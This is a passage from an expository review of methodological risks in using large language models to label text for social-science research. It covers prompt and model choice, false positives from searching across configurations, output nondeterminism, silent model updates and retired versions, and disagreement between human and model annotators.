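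LLM hacking resembles p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different control variables or ways of excluding outliers until a result becomes significant. In LLM hacking, the researcher changes the labels instead, and every new prompt in effect creates a new annotator. A researcher could do the same with human annotators by hiring new coders or rewriting their instructions until the desired result appeared, but that would be slow and expensive. By contrast, it cost Baumann and co-authors roughly $520 to obtain all their labels and confidence scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for about 145,000 texts and several prompts each.

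Another difference is that p-hacking requires repeated attempts, because a single planned test on error-free data gives a false positive about 5% of the time when there is no true difference. With GPT-4o's labels, a single honest attempt contradicted a null result from the human labels 26% of the time. "Hacking" is therefore an awkward word for the problem, since many of the researchers who reach such a false finding will have done nothing of the kind.

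The feasibility figures are less remarkable given the number of attempts. Five prompts and 18 models give 90 combinations. If each had an independent 5% chance of giving a false positive, at least one would do so 99% of the time. This is only a rough benchmark, because the combinations in the study all labelled the same texts and so were not independent. But it shows that a search on this scale should be expected to produce a figure near 100%, even if no single combination is especially bad.

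Many of the 18 models are also ones that a careful researcher would not choose. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, relay a similar criticism of a study that analysed one question in 3.6 billion ways. The critic, Auspurg, objected that most of those analyses were inferior and drowned out the valid ones. Baumann and co-authors partly meet this objection by repeating their search with the seven best models only:

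| Wrong conclusion available | All 18 models | Seven best models | Seven best, with at least two prompts on one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive | 94% | 70% | 59% |
| Missed effect | 98% | 68% | 61% |
| Reversed effect | 68% | 20% | 13% |

The risk of reversed findings comes mostly from the weaker models. But even models that a reviewer would have accepted at the time can still produce false positives and missed effects for about two-thirds of the hypotheses.

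The last column counts only cases in which one of the seven models gives the wrong conclusion with two or more of its prompts. This restriction lowers the false-positive figure by only 11 points. In most cases, therefore, at least two prompts produced the false positive, and a dishonest researcher could have presented their agreement as evidence of robustness.

### How much prompts contribute on their own

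Baumann and co-authors also ran a regression to find out which features of a test predict a wrong conclusion. Whether the prompt contained examples accounted for 0.1% of the variation that the regression explained, and whether it was detailed or brief accounted for 0.01%. These small shares seem to contradict the evidence that choosing among prompts can help someone obtain a false result.

The main explanation is that the regression recorded only whether a prompt had examples and how detailed it was. Two paraphrases of the same length without examples would be coded the same way, even if only one produced a false positive. Prompts A and B probably would be too. The regression explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong, so wording could account for some of the rest.

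The regression also controlled for F1, so its estimates of prompt effects leave out any wrong conclusions that a better prompt prevents by making the labels more accurate. That benefit could be important, because the best and worst prompts for the same model and task differed by more than 10 percentage points in F1 on average. In the regression, omitting examples raised the risk of a wrong conclusion by 0.3 percentage points, and brief prompts lowered it by 0.2. The paper's text says brief prompts raised the risk and recommends detailed ones, but differences this small are a poor basis for advice in either direction.

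Even when the type of prompt has no average effect, a researcher may be completely free to choose the result. For example, five prompts could be used to test many hypotheses for which there is no true difference. If exactly one prompt produces a false positive for each hypothesis, and each prompt does so equally often, every prompt is wrong 20% of the time. The type of prompt then doesn't predict errors, but a researcher who tries all five can always find a false positive. McLaren and colleagues found the same pattern in how personas affected accuracy.

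Still, the high feasibility figures come from searching models and prompts together, so they don't show the effect of changing prompts alone. According to the paper's summary, a handful of paraphrases is enough to present virtually anything as significant, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. An appendix reports feasibility under stricter conditions, such as the one in the last column of the table, but none of them holds the model fixed and varies only the prompt.

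The other results set rough limits on how often a researcher who used only GPT-4o could have found a false positive by choosing the prompt. Averaged over its prompts, GPT-4o gave a false positive for 26% of the hypotheses without a true difference. Picking the most misleading prompt for each hypothesis can't produce fewer false positives than the average, so the lower limit is 26%. The upper limit is 70%, because the seven best models, which include GPT-4o, together reached no more than that. The limits are rough because the researchers left out prompts for which a model gave too many invalid answers. Any figure in this range would be alarming, but "virtually anything" would require one close to 100%.

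Even that range would not isolate the effect of rewording, because only 36% of the prompts were paraphrases and some of the others differed in detail or examples. Baumann and co-authors have published their prompts and paraphrases, so other researchers could calculate feasibility for the paraphrases alone, one model at a time.

### What counts as a wrong conclusion

The study uses statistical significance to decide whether two conclusions agree. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the study counts a false positive, even though the two estimates may be nearly the same. Baumann and co-authors acknowledge this but defend the rule, arguing that social scientists still report their results in terms of significance.

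They also tested how often the two estimates differed, by putting both sets of labels in one regression and checking whether the gap between groups depended on who had done the labelling. For GPT-4o, the estimates were statistically distinguishable in 61% of the cases that counted as errors, but in only 45% of the false positives. More than half of its false positives could therefore be ordinary noise around the significance cutoff. Some of the datasets contain only a few hundred texts, though, so the test could easily have missed real differences. The estimates were also distinguishable in 28% of the cases where GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, so the two sets of labels sometimes agreed on significance but gave effects of different sizes. Among the effects that GPT-4o's labels correctly showed to be significant, only 2.7% were within 10% of the size that the human labels gave.

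Treating the human labels as correct raises a separate problem. Like Gilardi and colleagues, the researchers left out texts on which human annotators disagreed. For example, they kept a sentence about climate change only if at least five of its eight annotators agreed on its stance. The model would probably make more errors on a complete dataset, so leaving out the hard texts probably lowers the estimated risk. However, many tasks had only one human label per text, and when that label was wrong, a correct label from the model counted as an error, which raises the estimate. It is unclear which effect is larger.

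The regression on human labels can also be wrong because of sampling error. In a further check, the researchers replaced its yes-or-no result with an estimated probability that each effect exists. The overall risk changed little, but false positives became more common and missed effects became less common.

The hypotheses also differ from those in published research because a program generated them. Just under half of the splits used the texts' original metadata. Many of the rest used keywords, including words chosen because they produced the largest difference between groups. Keyword splits may be unusually prone to error because the model can read the keyword. If "Trump" in a tweet makes a model more likely to choose a particular frame, its errors will differ between tweets with and without the word. A split by the author's gender would cause this problem only if men and women write in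 ways that affect the model differently. The risk in a real study could therefore be higher or lower than 31%, depending on which groups the researcher compares.

The models are old by now. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and none of the others is newer than 2025. Baumann and co-authors found that replacing the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with the 70-billion one lowered the risk by only five points, and they found no evidence that the problem would disappear. But comparing model sizes within one generation gives only weak evidence about later models.

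### Published studies and newer models

Linde and colleagues provide the closest thing to an independent check of Baumann and co-authors' experiment, although they reran a different published study. In that study, Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to label 15,000 sentences by German politicians and found that signs of communion, a trait associated with warmth and cooperation, were more common among politicians from left-leaning parties.

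Linde and colleagues repeated the analysis in 960 ways, varying the labelling method, the sample of sentences and the statistical model. In 288 of these, an open-weight language model labelled the sentences. They used four such models, with and without an instruction to act as an expert coder, and three versions of the prompt, two with examples and one without. The rest used older kinds of text classifier.

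Most of the estimates had the same sign as the original, so the finding broadly held. Its size depended mostly on the choice of model or classifier, and two of the language models gave much lower estimates than the other methods. The other choices, including the prompt, generally made less difference, except for the choice of sample. With a smaller sample that had the same number of sentences from each party, most of the confidence intervals included zero.

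Missing labels may explain part of the variation. One model, Teuken, gave no usable label for more than half the sentences, and some parties had more missing labels than others. Birkenmaier and Lechner wanted to compare party positions, so discarding the unlabelled sentences could bias the result in much the same way as prompt B's false alarms.

This is more reassuring than Baumann and co-authors' results, but it comes from one study with one main finding. Linde and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the prompts systematically, and they left out DeepSeek-V3 because they could not guarantee reproducible output from a model hosted on someone else's servers.

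Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2025) varied the wording much more, trying 100 versions of the instructions for one rating task, from 32 words in telegraphic style to 563 words of Shakespearean prose. According to *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), the wording had very little effect on the correlations they used to judge the ratings. This is good evidence that style alone need not matter much. High correlations are less reassuring, though, when a study compares groups. In the invented example, the labels from prompts A and B have a correlation of 0.92, but only one prompt gives a significant difference between the groups.

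Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested whether findings still change with models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4. They kept the regression fixed and changed only the source of the labels. The sets of labels came from human experts, several language models prompted with and without examples, and RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that they trained on labelled texts. They compared the coefficient from each other set with the one from the expert labels.

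In one dataset, the labels recorded whether tweets by members of Congress were uncivil, and the regression related incivility to the member's party, chamber and gender. The coefficient for party changed sign depending on the source of the labels, so Republicans appeared more uncivil than Democrats with some labels and less uncivil with others. The best language model on this task, a small version of GPT-5.5 given examples, missed 47% of the uncivil tweets and labeled 16% of the civil ones as uncivil. If it missed more uncivil tweets from one party than from the other, that alone would distort the comparison.

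Some sources of labels in this test were poor choices. The worst got 48% of the labels wrong, and a check against gold labels would have ruled it out. A small change in the labels can also change the sign of a coefficient close to zero, so a new sign doesn't always mean a large change in the estimate. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that accuracy can't be the only basis for choosing a model. Errors related to a variable in the regression, such as party, may distort the estimates more than a larger number of unrelated errors. Even a few changed labels can shift an estimate if they belong to texts with a strong influence on the regression.

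They expected a third dataset to give stable results, because all the models had labelled every category in it fairly well. The coefficients were indeed similar whichever labels they used. Some findings were therefore stable with newer models, and accuracy within each category, which any study with gold labels can report, gives some indication of which findings are at risk. Like Baumann and co-authors' breakdown, though, these tests don't isolate the effect of wording, because the prompts differed only in whether they contained examples.

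## The same prompt on another model, another day or a retired version

A second researcher can copy the invented content moderation template word for word, send the same posts and still get different labels. The model's output may be partly random, or the provider may have updated the model or retired it, so the researcher has to use another. Randomness mostly affects borderline posts, but an update or a replacement can shift many labels in the same direction, which sometimes reverses a finding.

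### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same label

*Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists four reasons why identical requests can return different outputs: deliberate sampling, silent updates to the model, rounding and "expert routing". At temperature 1, the model labels the post about the suspended brother RELEVANT 73% of the time, so two runs agree on it only 61% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0, where the provider allows it, removes the sampling but not the other three causes.

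Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token, and the software splits long sums into pieces.

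*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a widely discussed Thinking Machines Lab post from September 2025, attributes most of the variation in output to changes in how many requests a server processes together. Many engineers had blamed the chips for finishing pieces of the calculation in an unpredictable order. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains the argument, the calculation usually gives the same result as long as the input has the same shape. But a provider processes many customers' requests in one batch, and its size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch size changes, the software may split the sums differently. The label for a text can therefore depend on how many other customers sent requests at the same moment. The researcher can't see or control this batch, unlike the batches of tweets that Pipal and colleagues put into a single prompt. According to a passage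 of the post that Willison (2025) quotes, services that run on chips other than graphics processors (GPUs) have the same problem.

In expert routing, a model built from many sub-networks, or experts, sends each token to only a few of them. A slight numerical change can send a token to a different expert.

If the answer is a single label, rounding should matter only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Near-ties are more likely to occur somewhere in a longer answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version altered responses significantly, even when the model always took the highest-scoring token. The effect was largest in reasoning models, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. A template that asks the model to reason before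 answering is probably harder to rerun exactly than one that asks only for the label.

Engineers can fix the batching problem, but the fix slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant code so that batch size no longer affects the sums. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-8B then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, with an overhead of about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running downloaded models, later cut the overhead to about 34% with a mode described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A researcher labelling 10,000 posts can easily wait a third longer.

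A commercial service has less reason to slow its servers for the sake of repeatable output. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for repeatable output forced its whole batch through the slower code, and the server's throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why providers seldom offer repeatable output, and proposes a method with less overhead that checks the output and redoes it where necessary. Until services adopt something similar, their customers have to accept some variation. A fixed random seed doesn't solve the problem, because it controls only the sampling.

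In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) found that combining three to five runs made outputs on finance and accounting tasks far more consistent. In their simulations, inconsistency between runs hardly affected downstream conclusions. They therefore see little risk of "G-hacking", their name for running a model repeatedly and reporting the most convenient run.

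Repeating the annotation reduces noise. If the model labels the post about the brother five times and the researcher takes the majority, the result is RELEVANT 87% of the time instead of 73%, and two researchers who both do this agree 78% of the time instead of 61%. But if the gold label for the post were NOT_RELEVANT, the majority would be wrong 87% of the time, compared with 73% for a single label.

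### One service over several months

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe two experiments by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling. In one, the researchers gave the same model the same labelling tasks over several months. In the other, they repeated one task many times and averaged the output. The results varied substantially in both experiments, with important effects on downstream estimates and their statistical significance.

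Part of the conflict with Wang and Wang may come from the tasks, since finance researchers and political scientists ask models for different things. Time may also explain some of it, because a simulation built on repeated runs captures noise but not anything the provider changes between March and June.

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling also had crowd workers repeat the labelling over several months. The workers' labels varied less from round to round than the language models' labels, except those of a Llama model run on the researchers' own computers, which varied less than the workers'. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compares several models with a single pool of workers. That objection is fair when the question is how much models differ from each other, but it doesn't explain why a proprietary model would vary more from one round to the next than one pool of workers. The Llama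 result suggests that the hosted service is a large part of the problem, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera draw much the same conclusion.

A model can change while its name stays the same. A name that includes a date, such as GPT-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one version, but other names refer to whichever version is current. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera give GPT-5.5-chat-latest as an example, and warn that models with "latest" in their names update silently. Even careful researchers don't always have a dated name to report. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) lists dated versions for three of the four proprietary models in its main comparison, but lists the fourth only as "Gemini-1.5-pro".

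Silent updates are a particular problem in a study of change over time. Suppose the researcher in the invented study uses a "latest" model name to label the posts from before the platform's rule change, does this in March, and labels the posts from after it in June. If an update in between makes the model raise more false alarms, talk about moderation will seem to have grown, just as it did with prompt B, but a reader would find nothing wrong with the template. An update can shift all the labels in the same direction, so its effect may not cancel out over 500 posts as ordinary run-to-run noise mostly would.

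The researcher can avoid this by labelling all the posts in random order within a few days, so that any update affects both periods about equally. If the project has to run longer, relabelling a fixed sample of old posts at each session would at least reveal the change.

### Different models, identical instructions

Cheng and colleagues gave seven models the same instructions for nine tasks from management research and compared the labels with human ones. These are the Cohen's kappas for four of the models on four of the tasks:

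| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of business proposal | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Breakdowns in customer service dialogues | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Intent of each remark in a dialogue | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Sentiment | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the seven models at finding breakdowns and the worst at classifying proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best on intent and the worst on sentiment. All these models are old, but Cheng and colleagues also tried newer versions, which mostly brought modest gains and did not change the main conclusions.

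Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. On the business proposals, the team also tried six prompts that contained the same guidelines but differed in where the guidelines appeared and in whether the prompt added a persona or asked for reasoning. Claude's kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.62 across these prompts, a slightly wider spread than across all seven models with a single prompt. On the breakdowns, however, the models ranged from 0.22 to 0.74. Since the models ran at temperature 1 on samples of a few hundred texts at most, gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

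Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu tested many more texts, relabelling the data from 14 political science papers with 15 models and a standardised prompt. The original labels came from human coders or from classifiers trained on human labels. In a summary of the results, Yang (2025) reports low agreement with the original labels and only moderate agreement among the models. Research notes titled *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation* give Krippendorff's alpha as 0.12 to 0.41 for models against the original labels and 0.16 to 0.69 for pairs of models. The larger models were more reliable.

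When the team reran the papers' regressions with the models' labels, 37% of the estimates led to a different conclusion from the original. Companion notes, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, define this as a change in sign or statistical significance. As in Baumann and co-authors' study, the p-value in some of these cases may only have moved from 0.04 to 0.06. The notes also report that the standard deviation of the estimates was 1.9 times their mean, but this ratio is hard to interpret because it becomes very large whenever the estimates average out near zero.

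The 37% is perhaps lower than one might expect given such low alphas, probably in part because rare categories depress alpha. Some of the original labels may also have been wrong, especially those from a classifier, so some of the changed conclusions could be corrections.

Changing the prompt's format had only a small effect, though smaller models and reasoning models were more sensitive to it. Adding examples improved reliability only marginally. The choice of model was more important, and a paper that printed its prompt in full but described the model as "an LLM" would leave that choice out.

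### Findings that reverse with the model

*Benchmark Illusion*, which Yang co-wrote with Dashun Wang, re-examines two published findings using eight models. In the first, from 2019, Rozenas and Stukal argued that Russian state television credits domestic politicians with good economic news and blames outside forces for bad news. Crowd workers labelled who each news fragment held responsible. With their labels, good news was about 24 percentage points more likely than bad news to be linked to Russian officials.

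Some of the models gave the same answer, including both sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite answer, that officials appeared more often with bad news. Any two sets of labels differed on 29% to 66% of the fragments. Gemma and the larger gpt-oss, whose estimates had opposite signs, differed on half of them.

With disagreement on that scale, the instructions probably left too much open. A fragment might mention a minister without clearly crediting or blaming anyone, and one model may count the mention while another does not. The crowd workers had to make the same judgement, so their estimate of 24 points isn't certain either. (Nakamura and colleagues had people and 13 models label the same texts partly to learn whether such disagreement comes from the models or the texts.)

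The second finding held up better. Kim and colleagues (2021) tested a reading programme on 5,494 first- and second-graders in 30 American schools. Trained raters scored the children's argumentative essays, and the programme raised scores on the social studies essays by 0.44. When the eight models scored the essays instead, the effect was always positive and significant, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B. That difference would matter to a school board weighing the programme's benefit against its cost.

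All eight estimates fell below the original. Noise in the models' scores may explain part of the shortfall, if the effects are in standard deviations, as effect sizes usually are. If a model's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the raters' scores and its errors were unrelated to the programme, an effect of 0.44 would shrink to about 0.29. Gemma's scores had that correlation, but its estimate was 0.35. The larger gpt-oss had the highest correlation, 0.73, but a lower estimate than Gemma. Agreement with the human raters was therefore a poor guide to which model would come closest to the human result. Success on the other study was also a poor guide, since Gemma came closest here but got the wrong sign on the Russian news.

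Two models with similar accuracy may not be interchangeable, because they can be right about different texts. *Benchmark Illusion* compares models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Models that answered more than 60% correctly gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions. The paper also simulates a study in which the true coefficient is 1.0. One annotator was 93.6% accurate, but its errors were mostly missed positive cases in the treatment group, and the estimate was 0.37. Another was 93.8% accurate, but its errors were mostly missed positive cases in the comparison group, and the estimate was 1.43. A third was only 85% accurate but made random errors, and the estimate was 0.62, closer to the true value than the other two.

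The same problem affects economists' scores for "occupational exposure" to AI, meaning how far AI could do or speed up the tasks in an occupation. Economists often get these scores by having a language model rate the tasks by a rubric. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) applied the dominant rubric to identical tasks with three leading models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement was as low as 57%.

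They then used the scores to estimate how AI affected the labour market, by comparing changes over time in more exposed and less exposed groups. Estimates for individuals differed in size by a factor of 2.4. At the county level, the estimated effect was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive but not significant with another's.

The models must also have ranked jobs differently by exposure, because the gap in averages can't explain the change of sign. If one model rated every task 3.6 times as high as another, the regression coefficient would be 3.6 times smaller but have the same sign and significance. Training may be one reason for the different rankings, since applying the rubric in effect requires judging what AI can do, and more recent training text describes more capable systems.

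*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) finds a similar pattern in scores based on company transcripts. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.52, and only about a third of the variation in a typical score came from the text. For several of the concepts, the choice of model mattered far more than which firm the text was about. The models had all the information they needed in the transcript and made no forecasts, so their disagreement wasn't just about an uncertain future. The models' averaged sentiment score had a correlation of only 0.29 with a traditional score based on word lists. The low correlation doesn't show that the word lists are right, but a study that switches from one measure to the other may be measuring something else under the same name.

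### When the original model is gone

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* first appeared in October 2023. By January 2024, the main model it analysed, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, was no longer publicly accessible. The researchers had repeated some of their experiments on open-weight models, which readers could still test, and found similar results with the larger ones. Cheng and colleagues warn that a model can disappear before a paper based on it gets through peer review. They note that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its user interface in 2025, brought it back and withdrew it again in 2026.

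How much others can check after that depends on what the researcher saved. If the archive for the invented study contains every post and the model's raw output for it, a reader can rerun the parser, count the refusals, hand-code a sample of posts and redo the regression. The reader still can't find out how the model would have answered a reworded prompt, or whether the researcher ran the original prompt several times and kept the most convenient result. If the archive contains only the final labels, the reader can't even check the parser.

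*From Prompt to Variable* (2026) shows how much researchers can learn from stored responses without access to the model. It studies shocks that companies describe in their financial disclosures, keeping the model's responses fixed and changing only the rules that turn them into data: which responses to accept, and which sections and labels to count. In one configuration, broader rules for sections and labels raised the measured incidence of current or past shocks from 34% to 89%. A regression coefficient for covenant distress (trouble with the conditions of a loan) changed sign in all four configurations, though the change was statistically detectable in only two.

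None of those rules would appear in a prompt template. The broader rules captured more records, but two language models acting as judges rated the additional records as less valid. The acceptance rules also shifted the sample towards shorter and more recent disclosures. *From Prompt to Variable* concludes that researchers should treat a failed extraction as missing data. In the invented study, a post that the model refused to label should likewise be treated as missing. A script that turned every refusal into NOT_RELEVANT would be easy to spot in an archive of raw outputs.

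Stored outputs preserve the old result, but researchers need a working model to label new posts. Cheng and colleagues propose choosing a backup model in advance. They use the term "robust reproducibility" for the ability to reproduce annotation results after the original model becomes unavailable. The first step in their framework is to reduce errors from vague guidelines, unreliable human labels and badly arranged prompts. Otherwise, a researcher who switches models can't tell whether the new model or one of these problems caused a difference in the results.

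The researcher then has the proprietary model and several open-weight models label the same texts, and estimates

logit P(label from model m matches the human label) = α₀ + αₘ

Here α₀ describes the proprietary model, and αₘ is the difference between it and open-weight model m. The standard errors account for all the models having labelled the same texts. Model m qualifies as a backup if the 95% confidence interval for αₘ includes zero. At least one open-weight model qualified in each of the five tasks for which Cheng and colleagues show this test.

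The test is too lenient because it treats a failure to detect a difference as equal performance. Cheng and colleagues consider samples of 100 to 200 documents sufficient. Suppose that, out of 200 posts, only the proprietary model is right on 27 and only the backup is right on 15. The backup is six percentage points less accurate, but McNemar's statistic is 144 / 42 = 3.4, just short of significance, so a test of this kind would accept the backup. With a smaller sample, a backup would pass even more easily.

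Their own results call for caution, because the test found a backup for annotating the intent of remarks in dialogues even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.43 and the best of the three open-weight models in the main comparison had 0.25. One reason is that each remark could have several intents, and the regression counted only exact matches while the kappa gave partial credit. A stricter researcher could set a maximum tolerable loss of accuracy beforehand and accept a backup only if the whole confidence interval stays within that limit.

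Even a backup with the same accuracy might not reproduce the finding. The two simulated annotators in *Benchmark Illusion* both had about 94% accuracy, but their estimates were far apart. It would be better to also run the downstream regression with each model's labels and report both coefficients. But Cheng and colleagues rightly want the test done before large-scale annotation begins, when a researcher who finds no acceptable backup can still choose a different model.

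### Open-weight or proprietary models

The main argument for open-weight models is that researchers can save the exact files and run them again years later. Fang and colleagues also recommend running them locally for projects that need privacy or long-term archiving, because confidential interviews can then stay on the researcher's computer. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera build their approach around open-weight models and add a proprietary one only as a final comparison, if money remains.

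They don't consider cost a serious obstacle. Renting a GPU for the models they tested often costs $0.50 to $1.50 an hour, and researchers at institutions with their own GPUs pay little or nothing. Models with 20 to 40 billion parameters often give them the best balance of performance and cost. Models with 70 billion or more are hard to run locally, and their stronger reasoning often doesn't improve results on a particular labelling task.

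Besides money, a downloaded model requires someone to install the software, choose the settings and keep it all working, which many social scientists have never done. A proprietary service needs only a few lines of code. *Same Text, Different Numbers* observes that researchers usually build their measures through such services, and cites cost, structured output and reproducibility as reasons. Reproducibility makes some sense as a reason if the alternative is typing prompts into a chat window, since a script at least records the settings, but less if the alternative is a downloaded model.

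Proprietary models can also be better at the task. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.47 on toxic language, against 0.39 for the best open-weight model. If a gap that large appears again on new gold labels, the proprietary model may be the right choice, because reproducible labels are of little use if too many of them are wrong. But on several of the other tasks the gap was small or favored the open-weight model, and a gain of one or two hundredths doesn't seem to justify losing the ability to rerun a study.

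Open weights don't guarantee exact replication. Coqueret and colleagues point out that a local model's output still depends on the hardware and software it runs on, so a replicator with a different GPU may get slightly different labels. Some researchers send their texts to a company that hosts open-weight models, which is cheap and means they don't have to install the model. They can still download the weights later, but while they use the hosted model, their labels can vary with how the company batches requests, as they can with a proprietary service.

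Open weights don't make a finding correct either. All eight models in *Benchmark Illusion* were downloaded and run at temperature 0, with settings chosen for reproducibility, so anyone with the same setup should be able to reproduce Gemma's reversed result for the Russian news. "Open" also normally covers only the finished model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera name only one family whose training is fully transparent, OLMo from the research institute AI2. In the reading study, a small OLMo model produced the estimate furthest from the human one.

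Researchers who have enough labelled texts can avoid generated answers. RoBERTa, the older model that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera train on labelled examples, is a conventional classifier, so it gives a text the same label every time if the software and hardware are fixed. They report that it still beats much larger language models on many applied tasks. But its results depend on which labelled texts it learns from, and its F1 might be 0.81 with one split of the data and 0.90 with another. Such a study has no prompt to publish, so researchers have to archive the training texts and the trained model instead.

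## Whether disagreement means error or an unclear codebook

Gemma and the larger gpt-oss gave different labels to half of the Russian news fragments. Disagreement like this can mean that at least one of the models is unreliable, or that the codebook leaves some texts with more than one defensible label, in which case two careful people would disagree about them too. A better model can reduce errors, but it won't help much with an unclear codebook, which the researcher needs to rewrite.

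### People and models split on the same texts

Nakamura and colleagues make the best case that disagreement comes from the texts and the codebook. They took one yes-or-no question from each of their 14 political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5, labelled all the texts. So did the paper's three authors, who are PhD students with training in political science. Another 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts each. Everyone had the same codebooks, and the three authors did not discuss hard cases, because the models would not have had access to their decisions.

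The coders agreed closely on negative campaigning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87) but no better than chance on emotive language in parliament (−0.02). The table separates the seven tasks with the highest human agreement from the other seven. Its last two rows show disagreement among the models, which is roughly the chance that two models picked at random give different labels. It is calculated as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes.

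| | Higher human agreement | Lower human agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and people, without Mistral-7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Disagreement among models where the coders were unanimous | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Disagreement among models where the coders split | 25.0% | 23.9% |

Except for Mistral-7B, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On the texts that crowd workers labelled, their alpha with the three coders averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models. Half of those texts were the ones the models disagreed on most.

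Specialists also disagreed more often on the texts where the models disagreed. Five political scientists each labelled 20 texts from one of two studies in their own field. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60% where the models agreed least.

If ambiguity is the cause, changing the prompt should also mainly change the labels of texts that people disagree on. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by running seven open-weight models with 64 prompts, which covered every combination of including or omitting six parts. On the tasks with higher human agreement, switching between two prompts changed the smaller gpt-oss model's label for about 4% of the texts where the coders were unanimous and 16.5% of those where they split. Five other models showed the same pattern. Mistral-7B was about equally unstable on both kinds of text (19% and 17%),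 as one would expect from a poor annotator.

Most parts of the prompt made little difference to agreement with the coders. Explicit rules for answering yes or no raised agreement by about 3 percentage points on average, a list of keywords by 1.6, a role by 1.3 and a ten-word definition by 0.6. These are averages, so the effects on particular models or tasks could be larger, as they were for personas.

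Ambiguity still doesn't account for all the disagreement. All three coders agreed on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts, yet at the rates in the table, those texts contribute about 45% of all disagreement between models. Weak models such as Mistral-7B probably cause some of that disagreement, and three coders can also overlook an ambiguity. But a researcher who sees two models disagree can't assume that people would have disagreed too.

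### When the codebook improves

One of the 14 studies, by Schub, used advice to American presidents during Cold War crises. Coders decided whether each passage was mainly about the adversary's politics or about military matters. With a revised codebook, agreement among the three coders rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with the coders at an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the revised codebook than with the original, perhaps because they could not handle the longer instructions.

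The coders had labelled the same passages before, and one of them had written the new codebook, so familiarity may explain part of the coders' gain. The crowd workers are a better test because each of them saw only one version, chosen at random. Disagreement among them, on the same measure as in the table, fell from 42% to 29%. Their agreement with the three coders rose only from 60% to 66%. With 10 workers on one version and 12 on the other, that rise could be due to chance.

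It is hard to tell what made the difference. Nakamura and colleagues say the revised codebook has clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But in the paper's appendix, the original and revised codebooks have the same definition and practically the same rules, and the only obvious addition is four example passages. The rules printed for the original are also much longer than the ten words that the team's template allowed, so the appendix may show the revised rules in both places. If the original rules are printed correctly, the examples made most of the difference.

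### What agreement with people cannot show

Matching the level of agreement among human annotators is easy when that level is low. It also doesn't show that anyone measured the right thing, since people and models using the same incomplete codebook can all make the same omissions, as can paraphrases of an incomplete prompt.

The three coders had written the codebooks and knew the hypotheses, so they were not neutral judges either. They had no training or practice round, and a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. Nakamura and colleagues compared their own labels with those of the original annotators in three studies, and found no more disagreement than among themselves. When they used the original codebook for a study of British party manifestos, the alpha between GPT-5.5 and the original expert coders was about 0.44, compared with 0.45 among the experts. These checks make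 it less likely that the result depends on three particular people. But with only 100 texts per study, the figure for any single study is uncertain, especially where few texts belong to the category.

Models may also agree because they make the same mistakes. If they all wrongly filed abortion bills under health, for example, those bills would look perfectly clear. Seven of the 13 models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and all 13 probably learned from much the same public text. On the specialists' easier texts, two models gave the same label 99% of the time, a model and a specialist 90%, and two specialists 93%. Models agreed with specialists almost as often as specialists agreed with each other, so there is little sign of shared error, but it could easily go undetected in 20 texts.

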